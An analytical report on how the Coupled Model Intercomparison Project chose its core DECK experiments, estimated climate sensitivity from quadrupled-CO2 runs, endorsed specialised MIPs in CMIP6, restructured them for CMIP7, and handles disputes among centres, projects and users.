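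The total understates the simulation required. It leaves out the spin-up, which can take several hundred years, and counts only one run of each experiment. The Panel strongly encouraged at least three historical runs, because a single run mixes the effect of outside influences with random variability. E3SM aimed for three to five, and five would bring the total to 1,661 years. A model used with both prescribed carbon dioxide concentrations and prescribed emissions also needed a second control and a second historical run, which would bring the original total to 1,666 years. These totals are still small compared with the roughly 40,000 simulated years of optional experiments that the specialised MIPs proposed for CMIP6.

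### The entry card

Eyring and colleagues call the DECK and the historical simulation the "entry card" to CMIP. A centre taking part in any specialised CMIP6 project had to complete these five simulations with the same model. The rule applied to each configuration separately, so a centre that changed its model's resolution, physics or treatment of atmospheric chemistry was expected to run all five again.

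This rule prevents a centre from running the core experiments on one version of its model and everything else on another. A researcher who finds a strange result in a specialised project can therefore look up how the same model behaves in the control run and how strongly it responds to carbon dioxide.

The Panel could grant exceptions, one model at a time, if the core experiments required a prohibitive amount of computing and the scientific case for including the model was compelling. It would first consult the chairs of the specialised MIPs involved. A model with very fine resolution might qualify, since it could be too slow to simulate 500 years of control climate but still be valuable for shorter experiments on storms.

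The rule depends a good deal on trust, because the modelling groups decide for themselves what counts as a new version. CMIP's guidance for CMIP6 modellers describes automatic checks that block badly formatted or mislabelled files, but these would not catch a centre that had changed its cloud scheme and kept the old version name. Eyring and colleagues describe submitting the entry-card runs as a best practice the groups had agreed to, and the Panel's role was to work with them to see that they followed it.

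### From the quadrupling run to climate sensitivity

Equilibrium climate sensitivity is the eventual warming after carbon dioxide doubles. Running a model until it stops warming would take thousands of simulated years, so scientists estimate the end point from the 150 years of the quadrupling run. The method, which Gregory and colleagues published in 2004, uses one equation:

N = F − λT

T is the average surface warming compared with the control run. N is the planet's energy imbalance, the heat arriving at the top of the atmosphere minus the heat leaving, in watts per square metre. F, the effective radiative forcing, is the imbalance that the extra carbon dioxide causes before the surface has warmed. λ is the additional heat the planet loses for each degree of warming.

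At the start T is close to zero, so N is close to F. As the surface warms, the planet loses more heat and N shrinks. The analyst plots N against T for each year and fits a straight line. The line meets the vertical axis at F, and its slope is −λ. The planet is back in balance where the line reaches N = 0, with a warming of F/λ.

That is the warming for four times the original carbon dioxide. The forcing rises roughly with the logarithm of the concentration, so each doubling adds about the same amount. A quadrupling is two doublings, and the sensitivity to a single one is therefore about F/(2λ). Here is the calculation for two imaginary models:

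| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| F (W/m²) | 7.0 | 7.4 |
| λ (W/m² per °C) | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Imbalance after 4 °C of warming (W/m²) | 3.0 | 4.6 |
| Eventual warming, quadrupled carbon dioxide (°C) | 7.0 | 10.6 |
| Climate sensitivity, F/(2λ) (°C) | 3.5 | 5.3 |

The calculation also shows that most of the difference comes from λ, which depends on feedbacks such as changes in clouds as the surface warms. If model A had B's forcing but kept its own λ, its sensitivity would rise only to 3.7 °C. If it had B's λ but kept its own forcing, its sensitivity would rise to 5.0 °C. A modeller looking for the cause of a very high sensitivity, which some CMIP6 models have, would therefore check the feedbacks first.

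The method assumes that the points lie on a straight line, but λ can change as the warming continues. Suppose model A has warmed by 5 °C when the run ends, leaving an imbalance of 2.0 W/m². If λ then fell from 1.0 to 0.8, the remaining warming would be 2.5 °C instead of 2.0 °C, and the sensitivity would be 3.75 °C. This change would not show up in the first 150 years. For CMIP7, *An evolving Coupled Model Intercomparison Project phase 7 (CMIP7) and Fast Track* (Dunne, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) recommends extending the run to 300 years to get a more robust estimate.

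The regression also leaves some statistical uncertainty in F. A more direct way to measure F is to keep sea surface temperatures and sea ice at pre-industrial values and change only the carbon dioxide. The surface then hardly warms, so T stays close to zero and N nearly equals F. CMIP made this kind of experiment compulsory only in CMIP7, although the Panel had considered it more than a decade earlier.

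### How the Panel and WGCM settled the first DECK

The Panel started with a survey in 2013, when most of the CMIP5 simulations had finished, and held special meetings on what had gone well and what was missing. CMIP5 had so many experiments that many centres could not consider running them all. Some centres felt that CMIP's timetable had begun to distort how they developed their models. Researchers were also increasingly interested in combining results from different phases, which required experiments that stayed the same.

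A planning workshop at the Aspen Global Change Institute in Colorado followed in August 2013, and WGCM discussed the plans in Victoria, Canada, that October. WCRP's *CMIP6*, a set of slides from that stage, lists eight experiments for the proposed core. Besides the five that later became compulsory, there were runs to measure radiative forcing and two projections of the 21st century, one with high emissions and one with low. The core was to change only slowly, over 10 to 15 years.

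By March 2014 the list had shrunk to five experiments. *Climate Model Intercomparisons* (Meehl, Moss and colleagues, 2014) proposed them and invited comments until the end of September. The new list dropped the low-emissions projection and the forcing runs, and joined the historical simulation to the high-emissions projection so that every model would run continuously from the 19th century to 2100. The future part would use RCP8.5, an existing CMIP5 scenario in which carbon dioxide reaches about 900 parts per million by 2100, more than twice the 2014 level.

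WGCM discussed the proposal at its 18th session, in southern Germany, on 8–10 October 2014. The agenda, WCRP's *WGCM 18 session* (2014), set aside 40 minutes on the first morning to agree on several matters, including the composition of the DECK, "except a few points". Later in the meeting, more than a dozen modelling groups gave presentations, including some from China, Japan, Korea, Russia, Europe and the United States, according to WCRP's page on the session. Meehl then summarised the groups' main recommendations, and Veronika Eyring, the Panel's chair, explained what they meant for the plans. WCRP's *WGCM18 report* (2015) records that refining the experimental design took up most of the session.

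The projection was dropped from the core experiments. By 10 November, the application form for specialised projects in WCRP's *Overview of MIPs that have applied for CMIP6 Endorsement* (2014) listed the DECK and the "CMIP6 Historical Simulation" separately. In their 2016 paper, Eyring and colleagues assign all future scenarios to ScenarioMIP so that the scenarios would have clear definitions and well-coordinated scientific questions.

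Leaving RCP8.5 out of the core experiments fits the rule that a core experiment should not depend on the inputs of one phase. Including it would have allowed a direct comparison with CMIP5 models, which had already run it. But every future model would then have had to use computing time on a scenario from an earlier phase, even after researchers had better estimates of future emissions.

The procedure gave centres and outside scientists real chances to object, and the list changed twice along the way. But it brought in few new decision-makers. Six of the seven people who wrote the March 2014 proposal were also among the seven who wrote the final design. They invited comments on their own plan and decided how to respond. Peer review came late. The paper reached the journal in December 2015, more than a year after the meeting in Germany, and the first centres were due to start their runs in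 2016. Reviewers could still improve the specifications, but reopening the choice of experiments would have been awkward.

### What CMIP7 added

The experiments have moved in and out of the core as follows:

| Experiment | October 2013 draft | March 2014 proposal | CMIP6 design | CMIP7 design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMIP, control, quadrupling and 1% runs | In the DECK | In the DECK | In the DECK | In the DECK |
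| Historical simulation | In the DECK | In the DECK, joined to a projection | Compulsory, outside the DECK | In the DECK |
| Radiative forcing runs | In the DECK | Left out | Strongly encouraged | In the DECK |
| High-emissions projection | In the DECK | In the DECK | Optional | Optional |
| Low-emissions projection | In the DECK | Left out | Optional | Optional |

Dunne and colleagues say they drew on experience from CMIP6, later surveys and feedback from the community. They do not name the centres or groups that asked for each addition, but the scientific origins of two additions are fairly clear.

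The radiative forcing runs address a complaint from the survey after CMIP5. Centres had not carefully measured the strength of the forcing in each model, so researchers struggled to explain why the models responded differently. In CMIP6 the Panel "strongly encouraged" the missing runs, calling the additional effort modest, and left their design to RFMIP, a specialised MIP on radiative forcing. CMIP7 makes three of them compulsory. These three use only the atmosphere part of each model, with sea surface temperatures and sea ice held at that model's own pre-industrial values, so centres don't have to simulate an ocean. Robert Pincus, who was lead author on RFMIP's 2016 protocol, is one of the CMIP7 design's 19 authors.

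Experiments driven by emissions came from research on the carbon cycle. In an ordinary historical run, modellers give the model the amount of carbon dioxide in the air each year. In an emissions-driven run, they give it the emissions, and the model calculates how much carbon the land and ocean absorb and how much stays in the air. Researchers need emissions-driven runs to study what happens after emissions stop or when people remove carbon from the atmosphere, because the land and ocean respond too. Dunne and colleagues cite a 2024 paper in support of the change. Its lead author, Benjamin Sanderson, is another of the 19.

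Committees normally include specialists in the experiments they adopt, but two of the people who helped decide on additional work for every centre had a professional interest in the results.

The Panel lets each centre run the historical period with concentrations, with emissions or with both. It did not require emissions, partly because the emissions-driven models in CMIP6 had carbon dioxide levels between 15 parts per million too low and 20 too high by 2014, the end of the simulation. The Panel hopes CMIP7 models will reduce these errors enough to make the two kinds of historical run interchangeable. Centres that use only emissions must still do the quadrupling and 1% runs with prescribed concentrations, so those results remain comparable with earlier phases.

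Moving the historical simulation into the DECK adds almost no computing, because the simulation was already compulsory. The new end date, 2021, adds seven simulated years. A centre that runs both kinds of historical simulation needs a second pair of runs, which takes roughly 440 simulated years: about 100 years of control before the historical run branches off, 172 years of control beside it and 172 years of the historical run itself. Extending the quadrupling run to 300 years adds another 150 years.

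The control run can also require a lot of computing. Dunne and colleagues recommend running it for at least 100 years before any other run branches off, so that analysts can measure the drift. They also ask that the control cover the full length of the experiments that follow. A centre that continues its projections to 2500, the end of the optional extensions, would need a control of about 750 years.

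The Panel's clearest refusal concerned meltwater. Most climate models do not fully simulate the melting of the ice sheets, and the missing fresh water from Antarctica may be one reason they fail to reproduce observed ocean temperatures near the continent. Dunne and colleagues report great interest in supplying this water as an input, but nobody could validate the possible datasets in time for a formal recommendation. The Panel was right to wait, since a poor dataset in a compulsory experiment would have put the same error into every model.

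Centres may still submit a single historical run, although the Panel wants several, and the 300-year CO2-quadrupling run is recommended but not required. CMIP7 also sets no standard for how stable a model must be after spin-up, because centres use very different spin-up methods and a strict limit could exclude models that are useful in other ways.

### Whether to keep the core fixed

The best argument for a small, stable core is that it creates a long record. Centres have performed the 1% run in every phase since the second, so a researcher can compare the transient response of a model from the late 1990s with that of a current one. Every change to an experiment makes its results a little harder to compare across phases. The CMIP5 specification held carbon dioxide constant after 140 years, while the CMIP6 specification let it rise to the end of the run. The two versions therefore match only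 for the first 140 years, though carbon dioxide both doubles and quadruples within that period.

A stable core also lets a centre run the experiments when its model is ready, without waiting for a new design. Additions to the core quickly increase the total computing required, because every centre has to run them. If 30 centres each extended one model's quadrupling run by 150 years, they would simulate another 4,500 years in total. Centres without spare computing time would have to give up something else or leave CMIP.

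The argument for changing the core is that a fixed set of experiments keeps its original gaps. The quadrupling run was new in CMIP5, and before that CMIP had no experiment designed to show how far differences in forcing explained differences in warming. If the organisers had treated the earlier set as final, scientists would have had no common way to do the calculation above. Models have also changed, and an experiment that prescribes the carbon dioxide concentration cannot test whether a model with a carbon cycle gets that concentration right.

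CMIP has tried to satisfy both sides by adding experiments and keeping the old ones. The forcing runs are the best justified additions, because they take little computing time and make the existing quadrupling run easier to interpret. The historical simulation is harder to defend as part of a fixed core. The 2016 objection still applies, because CMIP7 uses revised records of volcanoes, solar output, pollution and land use, so a difference from the CMIP6 run can come from the model or from the inputs. The simulation needed to be compulsory, but it already was, so CMIP did not need to add it to the DECK.

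The DECK will eventually stop being small if experiments are added but never removed. Eyring and colleagues say an experiment might join by becoming a benchmark that centres run routinely, but they give no procedure for removing one, and CMIP7 removed none.

A body for frontier AI evaluation would find it harder to keep its core tests fixed. A climate experiment has no pass mark, so an old one can still reveal differences between new models. Evaluators learn very little from an AI test with right answers once every model solves all its tasks, and developers may train on the tasks if they know them in advance.

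### How a poor choice would show

One sign of a badly chosen core is that the models disagree and nobody can find out why. The lack of forcing measurements came to light this way after CMIP5. Scientists had the warming from each model but could not properly divide it between F and λ, and they reported the gap in the survey. The draft core of October 2013 included forcing runs, but they were dropped within five months and became compulsory only with the design published in 2025. The delay may have been reasonable at first, since the Panel was trying to cut the workload and the method was less established, but it left the measurement dependent on volunteers again in CMIP6.

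Another sign is that the result depends on an arbitrary detail of the set-up. If a model's estimated sensitivity changes when the quadrupling run is extended from 150 to 300 years, the original estimate depended partly on the run's length. CMIP can detect this only if some centres run longer than the minimum, which is a good reason to encourage them to.

Centres' behaviour is also informative. If many of them asked for exceptions to a core experiment, submitted its runs late or skipped it, the experiment would probably be too demanding. If they all completed it but hardly anyone used the data, it would be a waste of computing time. It would also be a waste if every model produced nearly the same result, unless scientists had good reason to check that the agreement continued.

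The hardest fault to notice in a core experiment is that models pass it too easily. Modellers know the observed temperatures of the past century when they tune their models, so a close match in the historical simulation may be partly due to tuning. Researchers can check for this by seeing whether the models that match the past also agree in the quadrupling run, which has no observations to tune against. If they match the past equally well but have very different sensitivities, the historical run does not show which models have a realistic sensitivity.

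The Rapid Evaluation Framework will speed up some checks, but it is designed to find faults in models. A fault in an experiment usually appears only when someone compares many models and cannot explain their differences. CMIP7 will test the forcing runs in this way. Scientists will have a direct measurement of F for every model that completes the DECK, and if they still cannot explain why the models warm by different amounts, the core is probably missing something else.

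## Deciding which satellite projects to recognise

The core experiments show only how a model behaves in general. CMIP leaves more specific questions, such as how a large volcanic eruption changes rainfall, to the specialised MIPs, also called satellite MIPs. During CMIP6, a project could apply to become an "endorsed MIP". An endorsed project could distribute its results through the Earth System Grid Federation, and its experiments became part of the official design.

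Endorsement did not oblige any modelling centre to take part. Eyring and colleagues left each centre to choose projects according to its scientific interests. But under CMIP's guidance for modellers, a centre that joined a project had to deliver every experiment the project had ranked as Tier 1, the highest priority.

### Applying in 2014 and 2015

The CMIP Panel invited applications on 28 July 2014 and asked for them by mid-September, in time for WGCM's October meeting. Under the first version of WCRP's *Application for CMIP6-Endorsed MIPs* (2014), the Panel and WGCM's co-chairs would first decide whether to endorse each project, and then which of its experiments to include in CMIP6. They wanted fewer experiments in total than CMIP5 had, and warned that they might endorse a project but accept none of its experiments.

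Applicants had to name their co-chairs and steering committee and outline their goal, experiments, planned analysis and timing. They could supply the harder parts later, including the exact design of each experiment, the scientific gap it would fill and its likely benefit to other researchers and policymakers. Applicants also had to list the output they wanted centres to save and say whether they needed it for the whole of each run.

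By October the applicants had asked for far more than the centres could deliver. WCRP's *Report of the eighteen session of the Working Group on Coupled Modeling* (2015) describes 13 proposals on how the climate responds to outside influences, which requested a total of 310 experiments and 25,000 simulated years. The top priorities alone required 174 experiments and about 11,000 years, roughly 11 times the compulsory minimum for a model in CMIP6. The report estimates that the requests were probably five times what centres could expect to support. Some centres had more capacity than that implies. The Beijing Climate Center, for example, estimated that it could run about 15,000 years in total, and it planned to join 13 projects.

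Attendees at the meeting agreed that approving experiments one by one was too fine-grained, and WGCM replaced the two sets of criteria with a single list of ten. WCRP issued a new form on 10 November. Teams that had applied in September then had less than three weeks to revise their proposals to meet criteria that did not exist when they applied.

The revised applications went to WGCM, the modelling centres, WCRP's core projects and the leaders of its priority research themes. They also went to the co-chairs of the competing MIPs, so applicants reviewed each other. WGCM's members were to turn the comments into recommendations for each project by mid-February. Applicants had until 28 February to compile their data requests (CMIP, 2015).

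The process took longer than planned. The table compares the schedule WCRP published in December 2014 with dates from CMIP's archived log and, for the papers, from Eyring's *Overview Status CMIP6-Endorsed MIPs* (2016).

| Step | Planned | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Revised applications go to reviewers | 30 November 2014 | By 8 December 2014 |
| Final proposals reach the Panel | 31 March 2015 | By 8 April 2015 |
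| Panel and WGCM co-chairs announce their decision | 30 April 2015 | 20 August 2015 |
| Projects submit papers on their experiments | By December 2015 | About the end of April 2016 |

Some people at the October meeting worried, with reason, about conflicts of interest between applicants and reviewers. Veronika Eyring, who chaired the Panel and received the applications, was on the steering committee of one applicant, the atmospheric chemistry project AerChemMIP. Eyring's 2016 slides list Sandrine Bony, a WGCM co-chair in 2014, as a committee member of CFMIP, a project on clouds. CMIP's log does not record whether either stepped aside when the Panel considered those projects. The remedy proposed at the meeting was transparency and objective criteria.

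### The ten criteria

WGCM agreed the criteria in October 2014, and Eyring and colleagues included them in their 2016 paper. The table below paraphrases each criterion and gives the failure it helps to prevent.

| What a project had to do | What could otherwise go wrong |
|---|---|
| 1. Address at least one of CMIP6's three science questions | Centres spend computing time on matters outside CMIP6's aims |
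| 2. Show a connection to the DECK and the historical simulation | Researchers cannot relate the results to the model's basic behaviour |
| 3. Adopt CMIP's technical standards | Users must convert each centre's data before comparing it |
| 4. Define its experiments well, rank them in tiers, show that they are useful with several models and avoid overlap with other projects | Centres do not know what to run first, or run nearly the same experiment twice |
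| 5. Show that more than one modelling group has already performed each Tier 1 experiment, unless it differs only slightly from an established one | A flaw in the design comes to light after many centres have run it |
| 6. Have about eight centres committed to all its Tier 1 experiments and to the output needed for at least one of its science questions | There are too few models to compare |
| 7. Present a plan for analysing all the experiments | Centres produce data that nobody uses |
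| 8. Complete the questionnaire | Reviewers lack the information to compare projects |
| 9. Contribute a paper on its design to a special issue of a journal | Centres have no public, reviewed instructions to follow |
| 10. Consider writing a paper on the results with the modelling groups | Centres do the work and other people get the credit |

WGCM treated the criteria mainly as guidance. Eyring explained in 2015 that diagnostic MIPs, which request extra output from other projects' experiments but propose none of their own, had to meet only the criteria that did not concern experiments.

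The requirement to address a CMIP6 science question excluded almost no applicants. The three questions were how the Earth responds to outside influences, where models' systematic errors come from and what they lead to, and how to assess future climate change under uncertainty. All 21 applicants with experiments of their own claimed some relevance to all three, and 16 ranked the question about outside influences first.

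The connection to the core experiments had more practical effect. In December 2014, AerChemMIP proposed an experiment in which centres would repeat the historical simulation with greenhouse gases rising as they did in reality, but with emissions of short-lived pollutants held at their 1850 level. Researchers could then subtract the result from the ordinary historical simulation to estimate the pollutants' effect on the climate. Every centre had to run the historical simulation anyway, so the comparison required 165 new simulated years per centre instead of 330.

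The subtraction is reliable only if both runs use the same version of the model. At the October meeting, participants asked how strictly to enforce this, since rerunning the core experiments with a full chemistry model would take a lot of computing time. They agreed to aim for consistency and document every difference, even minor ones.

Prior testing by a second modelling group can reveal instructions that make sense only for the model the experiment's designers used. The second group will often find an ambiguous step, or a quantity that its own model cannot supply, and finding this with two models wastes much less work than finding it after 15 centres have finished their runs. An AI evaluation needs the same check, because tasks debugged with one company's model and harness may fail with another's for reasons unrelated to the model's ability.

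In July the Panel wanted two groups to have run every experiment. The final rule exempted small variations on established experiments and applied only to Tier 1, so a project could still put untested ideas in its lower tiers. But a new project had to persuade a second modelling group to spend time on its experiments before it had any official standing.

The minimum of about eight centres was never precise, and WGCM's members found the reason for it unclear. Some wanted a higher number for certain projects. A good argument for having some minimum is that researchers cannot tell which of two disagreeing models is unusual, but if seven out of eight agree, they can start by examining the eighth. This doesn't explain why the minimum should be eight rather than six or ten.

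A threshold also gives projects a reason to keep Tier 1 as small as possible, because centres commit more readily to less work. WGCM saw this risk, and some at the meeting said that projects should justify any cut in their simulations scientifically, not make it just to win endorsement. HighResMIP, which compares models at finer resolution, shows how Tier 1 can become the set of experiments that most centres can manage. By 2016 its Tier 1 contained only atmosphere runs for 1950 to 2014, partly so that weather forecasting centres could join. The coupled runs to 2050, which covered the period HighResMIP focused on, were in Tier 2.

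### How FAFMIP got through

FAFMIP, the Flux-Anomaly-Forced Model Intercomparison Project, was one of the smaller applicants. Models disagree about how much heat the ocean takes up as carbon dioxide rises and where sea level rises most, partly because their atmospheres pass different amounts of heat to the ocean. In FAFMIP, centres apply the same changes at the sea surface to every model, so researchers can see how differently the oceans themselves respond. Its five-person steering committee included Jonathan Gregory, who also developed the method for estimating climate sensitivity from the quadrupling run.

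WCRP's report calls the project "a very promising idea with a compact experimental design", but as of October 2014 few centres had shown interest, perhaps because it was new to them. Some attendees questioned whether WGCM should endorse a project with so little support.

FAFMIP's committee had until April 2015 to find more centres, and the Panel and WGCM's co-chairs endorsed the project that August. By November 2016, ten groups intended to take part. Five had already tested the design on older models, and the journal had accepted the project's paper, which included some of their results. Several groups planned to run the experiments during 2017, about three years after the project first applied.

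FAFMIP's Tier 1 required only three runs of 70 simulated years each, whereas in December 2014 AerChemMIP proposed at least 625 simulated years for part of the first of its three science questions. But joining FAFMIP took more work than running the simulations. Each centre also had to alter the code that links its atmosphere and ocean models and add new measurements of ocean processes.

FAFMIP's success is evidence that the threshold did not shut out every unfamiliar idea. It is weaker evidence that the process was open to newcomers, because the committee members came from well-known institutions such as the Met Office, GFDL and the Max Planck Institute for Meteorology. A team without such connections would have found it harder to recruit centres in six months.

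### Mergers, withdrawals and unexplained omissions

The December 2014 list of 26 applicants included two ocean projects, OMIP for physics and OCMIP6 for the carbon cycle. WGCM had told OCMIP6 in October to coordinate with OMIP, but the two applied separately. By the spring they had merged. The combined OMIP prepared two papers on its experiments, one for physics and one for chemistry and biology, and its leaders later said the merger had made communication between the two communities more efficient.

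*The CMIP6 Data Request* (Juckes, Eyring and colleagues) lists the 23 proposals that remained in spring 2015, 19 of which contained 195 experiments in total. Besides OCMIP6, two December applicants were missing from the list: ENSOMIP, on El Niño, and GDDEX, on ways of deriving regional detail from global models.

Two more proposals, PDRMIP and SolarMIP, were among the final 23 but not among the 21 that the Panel and co-chairs endorsed in August. PDRMIP would have studied how rainfall responds to different influences on the climate, and SolarMIP would have studied the sun's effect. In October WGCM had found that PDRMIP's application lacked important information, and someone had suggested that it share experiments with AerChemMIP. CMIP's announcement does not mention either project, so it is unclear whether the Panel refused them or their teams withdrew. Even objective criteria are unlikely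 to reassure applicants much if they can't see how the Panel applied them.

Eyring's slides still listed 21 endorsed projects in November 2016. WCRP's later *Overview CMIP6-Endorsed MIPs* lists 23. The two additions are CDRMIP, on removing carbon dioxide from the air, and PAMIP, on why the polar regions warm faster than the rest of the planet. WCRP does not say when or why it added them, though according to the November 2014 form, new proposals would be considered a year later.

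WCRP's *Overview CMIP6 Experimental Design and Organization* says the 2016 paper introduced 23 projects, but the paper's abstract says 21. WCRP probably updated the number without noticing that the paper could not have included the later additions. Dunne and colleagues give 22, which matches neither. They may have left out VIACS AB, an advisory board for people who use climate data, which WCRP counted as an endorsed project even though it is not a model intercomparison.

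### What the centres promised

Eyring's November 2016 slides give the number of modelling groups committed to each of the 21 projects. An asterisk marks a diagnostic project.

| Project | Subject | Groups committed |
|---|---|---|
| ScenarioMIP | Future emissions pathways | 26 |
| GMMIP | Monsoons | 21 |
| OMIP | Oceans | 21 |
| CFMIP | Clouds | 20 |
| C4MIP | Carbon cycle | 19 |
| DCPP | Predictions up to ten years ahead | 17 |
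| SIMIP* | Sea ice | 17 |
| AerChemMIP | Atmospheric chemistry and particles | 15 |
| HighResMIP | Models with finer resolution | 15 |
| PMIP | Climates of the distant past | 15 |
| CORDEX* | Regional climate | 14 |
| DAMIP | Causes of observed climate change | 14 |
| VIACS AB* | Use of results in impact studies | 14 |
| DynVarMIP* | Atmospheric circulation | 13 |
| LS3MIP | Land surface, snow and soil moisture | 13 |
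| LUMIP | Land use | 13 |
| ISMIP6 | Ice sheets | 11 |
| RFMIP | Radiative forcing | 11 |
| VolMIP | Volcanic eruptions | 11 |
| FAFMIP | Ocean response to changes at the surface | 10 |
| GeoMIP | Geoengineering | 10 |

Every project had more than eight groups, so by then the threshold excluded none of them. The counts are approximate. CFMIP's slide also gives a total of 20 but lists only 19 models or groups. LS3MIP's slide lists 16 participants, three more than the chart shows. PMIP claimed 21 groups with 26 models.

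Centres probably gave more weight to what their governments and funders wanted from them than to how much computing each project needed. Several institutions told WGCM that producing projections was part of their core mandate, which would help to explain why ScenarioMIP came first. Computing needs do not explain the ranking well. DCPP had seven more groups than FAFMIP, even though DCPP's leaders had estimated in 2014 that its main component would take between 3,000 and 6,000 simulated years, at least 14 times as many as FAFMIP's Tier 1.

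The commitments were also weaker than the word suggests. The schedule for 2015 called for a "firm commitment" from each centre by 22 April, but in November 2016 CFMIP's leaders described their 20 participants as having "expressed interest", and FAFMIP's ten were still said only to "intend to participate". The criteria set no penalty for dropping out.

CMIP's page on the endorsed projects lists the models that submitted data to each one, but CMIP does not seem to have published a comparison with the 2016 commitments. Making one would require matching models to groups first, since one group can submit several models. Without that comparison, nobody can say how well commitments predicted delivery, although the eight-centre rule relied on that prediction.

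### Community projects and the Assessment Fast Track

CMIP7 no longer endorses whole projects. Dunne and colleagues write that endorsement opened CMIP to new fields and communities but considerably increased the burden on modelling centres. Each project was optional, but when CMIP combined the requirements of all the projects, centres saw them as a single enormous request. Centres also wanted to finish everything in time for the IPCC's sixth assessment, so they tried to do research that could have waited alongside the urgent work.

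Specialised projects, now called community MIPs, organise themselves and choose their own timetables. A community MIP can follow all of CMIP's standards and publish its data on the federation's network, reuse only some of the standards, or work entirely outside WCRP. The Panel and CMIP's project office encourage projects to register and give them guidelines on good design, but do not approve or reject projects.

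The Panel still selects individual experiments, though not projects. For the Assessment Fast Track, it chose experiments from the community MIPs that would be useful for climate assessments and for services such as regional climate information. These include future projections and experiments on the causes of past change and on how particular processes work. All are optional, but a centre that wants its results in the next IPCC report has a strong reason to run them.

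In October 2014, WGCM asked the centres whether they would rather choose freely among the endorsed projects or have a "CMIP6 core" made up of the DECK and a few very high-priority experiments from selected MIPs. CMIP6 let the centres choose freely. The Fast Track, which CMIP adopted a decade later, resembles the proposed core.

How the Panel chose the experiments is less clear than the ten criteria were. Dunne and colleagues organise CMIP7 around four research questions, about ocean temperature patterns, dangerous weather, the links between water, carbon and climate, and tipping points. They say that most Fast Track experiments address at least one of these questions. But the Panel drew the questions partly from a subset of the experiments that the community had proposed, so this match is weak evidence that the Panel chose the right experiments.

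The name has also changed, from "AR7 Fast Track", after the IPCC's seventh assessment report, to "Assessment Fast Track". The journal's editors use the old name in an editorial statement published with the paper, while Dunne and colleagues use the new one, without explaining the change when they introduce the set. The new name fits better, because the experiments are also meant to serve national assessments and climate services, and the Panel describes this as the first of several possible fast tracks.

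CMIP has also divided its data request, the list of variables that centres must save from each experiment. In CMIP6 all the endorsed projects contributed to a single request, so they had to settle their needs on the same schedule. Juckes and colleagues expected that request to exceed 1,000 variables. In June 2026 CMIP (2026) announced a request in two parts. The harmonised part, which a CMIP task team developed with the wider community, covers the Fast Track. The unharmonised part will follow the first phase of Fast Track production and is for community MIPs on other timetables. Those projects will choose variables from a central registry and send their requests to the participating centres, subject only to technical requirements.

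A project can therefore ask for data without anyone first judging whether its science is worthwhile. Centres' files must still pass automatic checks before publication, and CMIP may remove any that don't comply.

### Gatekeeping or registration

The endorsement process made proposals smaller and clearer before it rejected any. In October 2014, 13 proposed projects included 310 experiments. By the following spring, there were 19 projects with 195 experiments. Much of that reduction probably came from the pressure to rank experiments, merge overlapping ones and find centres willing to run them. All but two of the final 23 proposals were endorsed.

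Yet the centres still ended up overloaded, partly because the criteria did not limit the total number of experiments or simulated years. Apart from the rule against overlap, the Panel could judge each project separately, so 21 good projects could all qualify and together require more than any centre could deliver. Making the same criteria stricter would not have limited the total either. The Panel needed a budget or a short list of priorities to do that, and the Fast Track provides such a list.

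Registration does not limit the number of projects and might increase it. WCRP now counts 40 specialised projects, compared with 23 endorsed in CMIP6, though the figures are not strictly comparable because a community MIP does not need approval. Centres no longer receive the requests all at once with an implied deadline, but each must now judge for itself which proposals are sound, which reviewers used to do once for everyone.

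This is the main drawback for quality. To be endorsed, a project needed a tested Tier 1, an analysis plan and a published design. Eyring reported that at least two referees reviewed every project's paper and that the Panel gave most of them a further review. That safeguard was imperfect, because the peer review came after endorsement. But a community MIP can now ask centres for computing time to run an experiment that only its inventors have tried, and the first centres to accept may be the ones that discover the mistakes.

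Registration makes it easier for newcomers to start, because a team with a new idea does not need to wait for the next phase or recruit eight centres within months. The team may have a harder time later, because endorsement helped people raise money. At the October 2014 meeting, WGCM expected that centres seeking support to take part could cite a project's importance for WCRP's research priorities. A registered project has no comparable approval to show a funder, which favours teams that already have money or contacts at several centres.

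On balance, CMIP was right to stop endorsing whole projects. The old process put new ideas through a long procedure and still left centres with too much work. Choosing a few priority experiments addresses workload directly and leaves everyone else free to propose what they like. The rule on prior testing is worth keeping, and CMIP could turn it into a disclosure requirement. Each project would state, when it registers, which groups have already run each experiment and with which models. New teams could still register untested ideas, and a centre would know before volunteering that it would be the first to run them.

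## Settling disputes between modelling centres, projects and users

Centres, specialised projects and users want different things from CMIP. Every variable a project adds to the data request helps its own researchers but gives the centres more work. Users want to know which models and scenarios to believe, and scientists disagree about that. The committees respond to complaints about workload with consultations, revised plans and new panels. They mostly leave the IPCC and data users to decide which models to believe.

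### Where a complaint can go

Most disagreements come up during consultation, before any committee has decided. CMIP (2024) described this process for the Assessment Fast Track in slides for a European geosciences conference. A task team drafted a set of experiments after talking to the chairs of the specialised MIPs. CMIP sent the first version to the modelling centres and asked for their views and whether they would be ready for CMIP7. A second version went out for further comment, and WGCM endorsed the result in March 2024.

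The Panel also postpones decisions. CMIP says it will consider "in the future" whether to add experiments from LMIP and OMIP, projects on land and ocean models, to the compulsory DECK. It wants more testing before it creates a separate core for emissions-driven models. Postponement spares the centres extra work without rejecting any proposal, but it leaves proposers without a date to plan around.

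A committee can refer a question to its parent. Under the terms WCRP adopted for WIP in 2024, WIP could ask WGCM to endorse a decision that would affect the whole community's coordination or resources. Otherwise it only had to report significant decisions once a year, so WIP itself judged which disagreements were important enough to refer.

Some requests from outside CMIP went straight to WGCM. CMIP's data policy had a "ShareAlike" condition, which requires anyone who publishes an adapted version of the data to use the same licence. In December 2020, WGCM asked its co-chairs to invite the IPCC to propose an exemption for WGCM to consider. The co-chairs were also to think about the implications beyond the IPCC and secure wider agreement before the final decision. WGCM was a sensible place to send the question because it brought together the groups whose data the policy covered.

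Technical problems usually go to a small group. WIP could let named members develop a piece of software through regular meetings and testing, without putting every detail to the panel. The full panel had to approve the final result by consensus before announcing it publicly. For larger tasks, CMIP and WIP set up temporary task teams. One team recommended how to credit the people who create CMIP data, and CMIP then closed it in March 2024, according to CMIP's annual report for that year. Under WIP's terms, task teams had to take any disagreement they couldn't settle themselves to WIP's co-chairs.

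Anyone can join some of the technical discussions. WIP's terms required the panel to do its technical work in public repositories. The *2025-10-29 update* (2025) from input4MIPs, the project that distributes CMIP's forcing datasets, urged centres and data analysts to test preliminary versions and report problems on the project's online forum. Posting there is probably the quickest way for a user to get a mistake fixed, since the people who can correct the dataset read the forum.

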